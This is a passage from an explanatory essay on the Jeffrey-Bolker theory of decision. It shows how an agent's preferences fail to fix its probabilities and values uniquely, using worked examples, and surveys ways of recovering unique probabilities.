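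The agent's further choices can usually distinguish them. If the agent learns for certain that the thermometer is broken, it will pay up to 5 in one case and 10 in the other. But in the theory that Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, even a complete list of an agent's preferences may not be enough to do so.

In Jeffrey's theory, which is a form of EDT, an agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a value V(A), which is the average value of the different ways A could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated when preferences can be represented in this way and how far they determine the numbers. If P and V represent an agent's preferences, so do

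P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d)

as long as three conditions hold. First, ad − bc must be positive, so that V′ rises whenever V does. Second, cV + d must be positive for every proposition the agent considers possible, so that no probability becomes negative. Third, cV + d must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

The forum post *probability is real and value is complex* explains why this works by plotting each proposition as a point, with P as one coordinate and P × V as the other. If two propositions can't both be true, we get the point for "one or the other" by adding their coordinates. The new coordinates are fixed mixtures of the old ones:

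P′ = dP + c(PV) and P′V′ = bP + a(PV)

They therefore add up in the same way, and V′ is still a correctly weighted average.

Suppose an agent thinks a good state and a bad state are equally likely, and values them at +1 and −1. Let a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 1/2. The good state's new probability is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and its new value is 1/1.5 = 2/3. The bad state's new probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its new value is −1/0.5 = −2.

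| State | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Bad | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The average value is 0 on both descriptions. On the first, the agent's beliefs and values are evenly balanced. On the second, it thinks the bad state is unlikely but dreads it. Both descriptions imply the same preferences, so we can't determine from preferences alone how much of the agent's attitude is belief and how much is value.

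The change can also affect what an act seems to be evidence for. In an example from the post, a traveller can go left or right. In Left World, going left is worth +1 and going right −1. In Right World, going left is worth −0.5 and going right +0.5. She starts by giving the four combinations of world and direction equal probabilities, so her choice is not evidence of which world she is in. After the transformation above, the probability of Left World is 67% if she goes left and 29% if she goes right, but she still prefers to go left.

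Causal structure can rule out the second description. If we know that the traveller believes her choice neither affects the two worlds nor gives evidence about them, the correlation shows that the new probabilities are not hers. A commenter on the post made essentially this objection, but to use it we need to know more than which path she prefers.

Direct comparisons of confidence can also help identify an agent's probabilities. For finite sets of comparisons that meet certain conditions, *qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* proves that only one probability function fits both the agent's preferences and its judgements about what is more likely. If the agent is equally confident of the good state and the bad one, its probabilities can't be 0.75 and 0.25.

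Watching the agent learn doesn't by itself distinguish the two descriptions, because they still imply the same preferences after we update both on the same evidence by Bayes's rule. We also need to know something about how the agent's beliefs respond to evidence. For example, if it bases its beliefs on frequencies and has seen the good state on 500 of 1,000 similar days, a probability of 0.5 fits its record and 0.75 doesn't.

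A more traditional method, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, uses bets. If the agent is indifferent between winning a prize in the good state and winning it in the bad one, it should consider the two states equally likely. This assumes that the agent values the prize equally in both. An agent that thinks the good state is three times as likely, but values the prize three times as much in the bad state, would also be indifferent. According to the post, Savage's axioms do rule out the transformation, but this is cheating.

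Extreme values can also make the probabilities unique. The transformation above fails if any possible state has a value of −2 or less, because that state's new probability would be zero or negative. If an agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0, so the probabilities are unique.

Even where the transformation applies, it doesn't make the four thermometer agents equivalent. It preserves every preference, so it can't turn an agent that refuses to pay for the repair into one that pays up to 3. It also preserves certainty, because P′ is zero only where P is zero. An agent that has ruled out a broken thermometer has ruled it out under every description, and no change to its values will make it check.
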